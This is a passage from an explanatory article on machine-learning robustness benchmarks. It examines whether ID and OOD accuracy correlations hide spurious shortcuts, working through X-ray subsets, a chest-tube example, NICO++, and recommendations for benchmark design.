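The X-rays come with medical and demographic records, so the researchers could check who was in the subset. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the heart and central part of the chest. The share of images labeled "No Finding" was nearly the same in the subset (39%) as in the full data (38%), but the share labeled "Pleural Other" was higher in the subset (68%) than in the full data (61%). Sex,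 race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. An arbitrary selection would probably not produce these differences, but the differences don't show which features the models used.

Most of the other datasets have no such records. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones include bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The researchers also had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", which is implausible for a dataset of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers themselves call the approach inconsistent.

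### Would any search have found this?

One objection is that OODSelect looks for negative correlations and so will tend to find them. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B. Of 100 OOD images, both models get 70 right, only A gets another 15 right, only B gets another 5 right, and both miss the last 10. A leads 85% to 75%. Removing the 15 images that only A gets right leaves 85, on which B leads by 75 correct answers to 70. A subset on which B leads exists whenever B gets at least one image right that A gets wrong.

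The held-out models are the best evidence that the selected examples did not merely happen to suit the weaker models in the first group. If they had, the pattern should have disappeared with new models, and for the X-rays it clearly did not. The researchers also repeated the test with separate architecture families. They used ResNets, for example, either to choose the examples or to compute the final correlation, but never both. The correlation changed in strength, but their conclusions held. The search also did not always succeed, since it found almost nothing in PACS with 2,804 models.

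Random subsets of the sizes in the table have correlations within 0.02 of those for the full data. This rules out subset size as the cause, but it doesn't address the objection, because nobody searched for those subsets. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting a model's OOD performance, reports a related result for groups that nobody chose by their outcome. The methods failed on datasets whose groups had strong spurious correlations, but not when the researchers divided PACS by category. So dividing a dataset does not by itself make OOD performance unpredictable.

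The hardest examples are a more demanding control, and their correlations are less consistent than the paper's summary, which describes them as near zero. For the X-rays, the correlation is 0.00 up to 1,000 images, probably because nearly every model gets all of them wrong, so there is no variation to correlate. The correlation then falls to −0.44 at 7,500 images and rises to +0.84 at 55,000. Difficulty could therefore explain part of the effect in subsets of a few thousand images, although OODSelect reaches −0.98 at 7,500. Difficulty can't explain the effect in the largest X-ray subset or the CivilComments subset. At the sizes in the table, the correlations for the selected and the hardest examples differ by 0.10 for VLCS and 0.18 for Terra Incognita. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.18, so neither difference is clear.

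The sizes of the subsets are also easy to misread. In the example with two models, the subset held 85% of the images, but A did worse than B on only 5 images. The 70 images that both models got right made the subset larger without changing which model was ahead. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Ghassemi says that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. This refers to average accuracy over a subset of that size, so it does not mean that the model misdiagnoses 75% of patients, or even does worse than its rivals on most of them.

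None of these controls establishes that a shortcut is the cause. The X-ray collections also differ in their annotation guidelines. If a model has learned one set of guidelines very well, its predictions will match the labels less often at a hospital that labels borderline images differently. New models would show the same pattern. Wrong labels would have a similar effect, since a better model's predictions match them less often.

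Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a verbal description, without training them on the task. On the selected subsets, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, with correlations from +0.62 for VLCS to +1.00 for Camelyon17. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, the better vision-language models should have done worse on the subsets too. The result is equally consistent with a difference in guidelines and with a shortcut, because a model that never trained on the ID data would have learned neither. The researchers warn against taking the result as evidence that these models are robust, since the ID and OOD sets may both be unfamiliar to them, or both familiar.

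### How a misspecified benchmark can contain a good test

Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that benchmarks with accuracy on the line "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore". Yet the follow-up appears to find such correlations in these benchmarks. Both claims can be true only if the first is about the test set as a whole.

Whether a benchmark is well-specified depends on an average. Let D be the OOD accuracy of the domain-general predictor minus that of a model that exploits the shortcut. If a share p of the OOD data belongs to group A and the rest to group B, then

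D = p·D_A + (1 − p)·D_B.

The benchmark is well-specified if D is positive. But D can be negative while D_A is positive, in which case group A alone would be a well-specified test.

In the earlier two-feature example, a model that uses only the stable feature scores 84.1% everywhere. A model that adds the spurious feature scores 92.1% where that feature keeps its full strength and 50.0% where it reverses. If it reverses in a tenth of the OOD data, the second model still scores higher overall, at 87.9%, despite being 34 points behind in that tenth. The benchmark remains misspecified until the reversed share reaches 19%. If the spurious feature only weakens to r = 0.3, the second model is 2 points behind in the affected part, which can make up almost 80% of the data before the overall ranking changes. A misspecified benchmark can therefore contain a subset as large as the X-ray one.

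Other researchers have suggested that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues disagree, using the link between occupation and gender as an example. If the link is common everywhere, it will appear in both the training and test data, so a model that relies on it will score well but fail people who don't fit the pattern. They consider a correlation harmful if it misleads the model about an identifiable part of the population, regardless of how well the model does on average.

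Salaudeen and colleagues also say that OODSelect produces test sets that satisfy the conditions in the full paper. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a benchmark without accuracy on the line isn't necessarily well-specified, and they did not compare any model with a domain-general predictor on the selected subsets. The results do support the more modest claim in the NeurIPS proceedings abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples.

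## What follows for claims of robustness and for the design of benchmarks?

A high OOD score can support three claims, but on a misspecified benchmark it is good evidence for only one, that the model works on the new source of data.

| Claim | Does a high score on a misspecified benchmark support it? |
|---|---|
| The model works on this new source | Yes, for that source and others like it |
| The model does not rely on spurious correlations | No, because a model that relies on them also scores well |
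| One training method resists spurious correlations better than another | No, because the more resistant method may score lower |

In the earlier two-feature example, the predictor that used the shortcut was still more accurate when the shortcut was only half as strong. A researcher who tested a new method on such a benchmark would conclude that the method had failed, even if it had removed the shortcut as intended. A well-specified benchmark avoids this problem, but only for the shortcuts that its shift makes harmful.

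### The chest-tube case

The collapsed-lung model that Koyejo described to Stanford HAI shows why the difference matters. Suppose another hospital's archive holds 1,000 images of collapsed lungs, 800 of which show a chest tube. One model reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a tube, so it finds 800. A second model relies on the appearance of the lung itself and finds 75% of cases with or without a tube, or 750 in total. If neither model raises false alarms, the tube model is more accurate on this archive. But it misses all 200 cases without a tube, of which the second model finds 150.

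The tube model's score supports the claim that it can find most of the collapsed lungs in this archive, which might be useful to someone sorting old records. The score doesn't justify using the model in an emergency department, where patients don't have tubes yet. Testing on more archives wouldn't reveal this problem, because doctors at other hospitals also insert the tube after the diagnosis. The shift that matters is from treated to untreated patients, and a test on images without tubes would expose the problem.

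Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the research literature and found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it could cause harm. Their main example is a pneumonia model that had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so a test at a new hospital could reveal the problem. The link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs, however, may hold in every archive. If the domains are archives, the tube then counts as a stable feature, and even the domain-general predictor could use it. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide where the model will be used before they can say which features are stable.

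### What the researchers recommend

According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and colleagues' first recommendation is to prefer datasets without accuracy on the line. This is useful as a first screening, although label noise can also remove the line, and a set of similar models can produce one on a sound benchmark. Researchers still report results on datasets that would fail the screening. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, reports average gains of more than 2 points on PACS and 4 on VLCS, which both show accuracy on the line, and more than 3 on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The gains are evidence that the new method works better on these domains, but not that it relies less on shortcuts.

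The team also warns against averaging results across datasets. In DomainBed, averaging hid invariant risk minimization's large lead on Colored MNIST, but an average can also exaggerate a method's success. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the same method on three datasets where the link between some feature and the label changes. It averaged 73.0%, compared with 63.1% for ERM. Almost all of that lead came from Colored MNIST, where it scored 60.2% and ERM scored 29.9%. On CelebA it was 1.8 points worse than ERM, and on NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, its lead of 1.2 points was within the margin of error.

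Someone who has to pick one method for a new problem still needs a way to combine benchmark results. Bell and colleagues tried two alternatives to averaging over every benchmark. The first, averaging only over the benchmarks that met their criteria for validity, led to a better choice on six of nine datasets. The second was to take the best method from the single benchmark whose K, their measure of how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty, was closest to that of the new dataset. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, so similarity between benchmarks is a helpful guide but not a dependable one. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures taken indoors and outdoors, the method chosen by similarity scored 72.3% on the worst group, while the one chosen by averaging over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%.

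The third recommendation is to choose models using a test that resembles deployment, because a test that doesn't can favor models that rely on shortcuts. Choosing settings on held-out data from the training domains carries this risk, yet *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its field do so. Ye and colleagues chose settings on the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA, because very high training-domain accuracy often goes with low accuracy elsewhere when a shortcut is involved. But developers don't have labeled data from an unseen domain. A compromise is to choose settings on a separate set of OOD data, as Ye and colleagues did for Camelyon17 and NICO. For the collapsed-lung model, that set would have to include untreated patients, because another archive full of chest tubes would again favor the model that relies on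 them.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change a correlation without anyone having to identify the shortcut and plant a reversal. A model might treat a doctor's order for a chest scan as a sign of serious illness. If hospitals start scanning mild cases during a pandemic, that link weakens while diseased lungs look the same. However, a pandemic can also introduce a new disease, which changes the features a model ought to use. The data therefore tests shortcuts well only if the stable features stay fairly stable and the shortcut weakens past the threshold where relying on it does harm.

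### Different benchmarks for different shifts

Ye and colleagues divide distribution shift into two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in only one of the two datasets, such as a drawing style absent from the training data. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both but have a different relation to the label. Let z stand for features that do not determine the label, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. The two quantities are

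diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both.

Each lies between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to predict which dataset an example came from, then comparing how the network's learned features are distributed in each dataset.

By this measure, diversity shift dominates PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, and correlation shift dominates Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified CelebA. Ye and colleagues scored 15 specialized methods on each dataset by whether they fell below, within or above ERM's margin of error. Three methods outscored ERM on the diversity-shift datasets and two did on the correlation-shift datasets, but none did on both. PACS can therefore be a good test of whether a model recognizes a guitar in an unfamiliar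 style even though it is a poor test of whether the model uses style as a shortcut. Salaudeen and Koyejo rearranged the same pictures to test for that shortcut, and ERM did worse than guessing.

A large correlation shift does not guarantee a well-specified benchmark. The formula uses absolute differences, so it gives the same value when a cue's reliability falls from 90% to 60% as when it rises from 60% to 90%, even though the rise would help a model that relies on the cue. Ye and colleagues also found a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the pair for which Miller and colleagues had reported an almost perfect line.

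Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, seem to want the opposite of what Salaudeen's team wants. They argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, meaning that the images differ between domains, and a small concept shift, meaning that the rule connecting images to labels stays the same. Their reason is a lower bound on any model's error:

test error ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

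If the same images have different labels in two domains, no method can learn the test domain's labeling rule from the training domain, so every method's score includes errors that none could have prevented. Zhang and colleagues built NICO++ to avoid this, with more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass, water and dim light. They estimate its concept shift, the difference in labeling between domains, at 0.19, compared with 0.54 for PACS.

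The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because they are concerned with different relationships. A cow on sand is still a cow, so the rule from whole images to labels can stay fixed while the link between background and label reverses. A model that relies on a shortcut such as the background can therefore do poorly on a benchmark with no concept shift, meaning no change in that rule.

The estimates of concept shift are harder to reconcile with Salaudeen's criterion. A giraffe in PACS is labeled "giraffe" in every style, so real disagreement about labels can't explain a concept shift of 0.54. Zhang and colleagues estimate each domain's labeling rule with a model trained on that domain, and two such models can disagree because they learned different shortcuts or because one was not trained on the other's style. Selecting benchmarks for a low estimate may therefore favor those on which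 ordinary training already transfers well. Bell and colleagues' K was −0.47 on their version of NICO++, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main source of difficulty there.

NICO++ does make small differences between methods easier to trust than PACS does. When Zhang and colleagues repeated ERM with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS. Using the test data to choose a model improved ERM by 0.39 points on NICO++ and by 2.66 on PACS.

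Researchers can also use the same photographs to test whether models rely on shortcuts, if they divide them differently. In one arrangement, Zhang and colleagues assigned settings to each category at random, so a background common for one kind of object in training could appear with another in the test. ERM scored 74.2% and a method called StableNet 77.4%. StableNet's lead nearly disappeared in a second arrangement, which avoided spurious links between the main training settings and the labels. There, ERM scored 78.0% and StableNet 78.2%. But EoA, which averages models, beat ERM by 1.6 to 2 points in both arrangements.

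### The case for natural benchmarks

A defender of existing benchmarks can reply that they sample the changes users actually encounter, and that a shortcut that works almost everywhere is worth using. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the best evidence for this view. Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, and sorted the features by whether they plausibly cause the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes, in both familiar and new domains. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the burden of proof is on proponents of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods perform better.

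In reply, Machlanski and colleagues apply the conditions from Salaudeen's 2024 workshop paper and argue that the shifts in three of these datasets were too small to make the non-causal features harmful. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, and in their own simulations, too, causal features did best only when the shift was strong. The remaining dispute is about how often strong shifts happen, and 16 public datasets can't show how often rare ones occur.

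The answer also depends on how much harm a failure does. Judged by average accuracy, the shortcut in the two-feature example is worth using if it reverses in less than 19% of the data. A photo-sorting service could reasonably accept that standard, but a hospital might not, because a missed collapsed lung is much more serious than a false alarm and the failures would fall mainly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

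ERM's ties with specialized methods are weaker evidence about natural benchmarks than its wins over causal features. A tie can mean that the shortcut did no harm or that the specialized method failed to remove it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers the second explanation for benchmarks like those in DomainBed, where the changes are subtle and involve many features at once. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, ERM scored 69% and invariant risk minimization 72%, but an oracle that saw the digits in gray scored 82%. Color clearly hurt ERM, and invariant risk minimization recovered only 3 of the 13 lost points. Without the oracle's score, the result would have looked close to a tie. With 2,000 images, the gap between ERM and the oracle shrank to 3 points (90% versus 93%).

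Benchmarks can also be valuable for ranking models even if their scores don't carry over to other data. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with unrelated categories and noisy labels from the web, then trained nine well-known network architectures on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their relative improvements correlated at 0.99, although the best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet. This supports using ImageNet to decide which architecture learns better, but it isn't evidence about shortcuts, because each network was tested on the same kind of data it had trained on. Salaudeen and Hardt also caution against extending the result to benchmarks that are used to measure what a model can do. Rankings of methods for resisting shortcuts are much less stable, as the conflicting results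 on Waterbirds and NICO++ showed.

### How far the evidence reaches for language models

Salaudeen and colleagues use CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, to extend their concern to language models. The text models in the follow-up range from BERT (2018) to GPT-2 (2019). They classified comments, and the ID and OOD data were clearly separated. It is often unclear which text is unfamiliar to a current model trained on a large part of the web, so the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is harder to define, let alone interpret.

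Evidence of shortcuts is more direct in newer models that process both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) on questions that involve spurious correlations, then testing them on types of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share of spurious-correlation questions in training rose, accuracy on the unseen types improved, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary questions would therefore have ranked the fine-tuned models lower, even though they handled misleading cues better.
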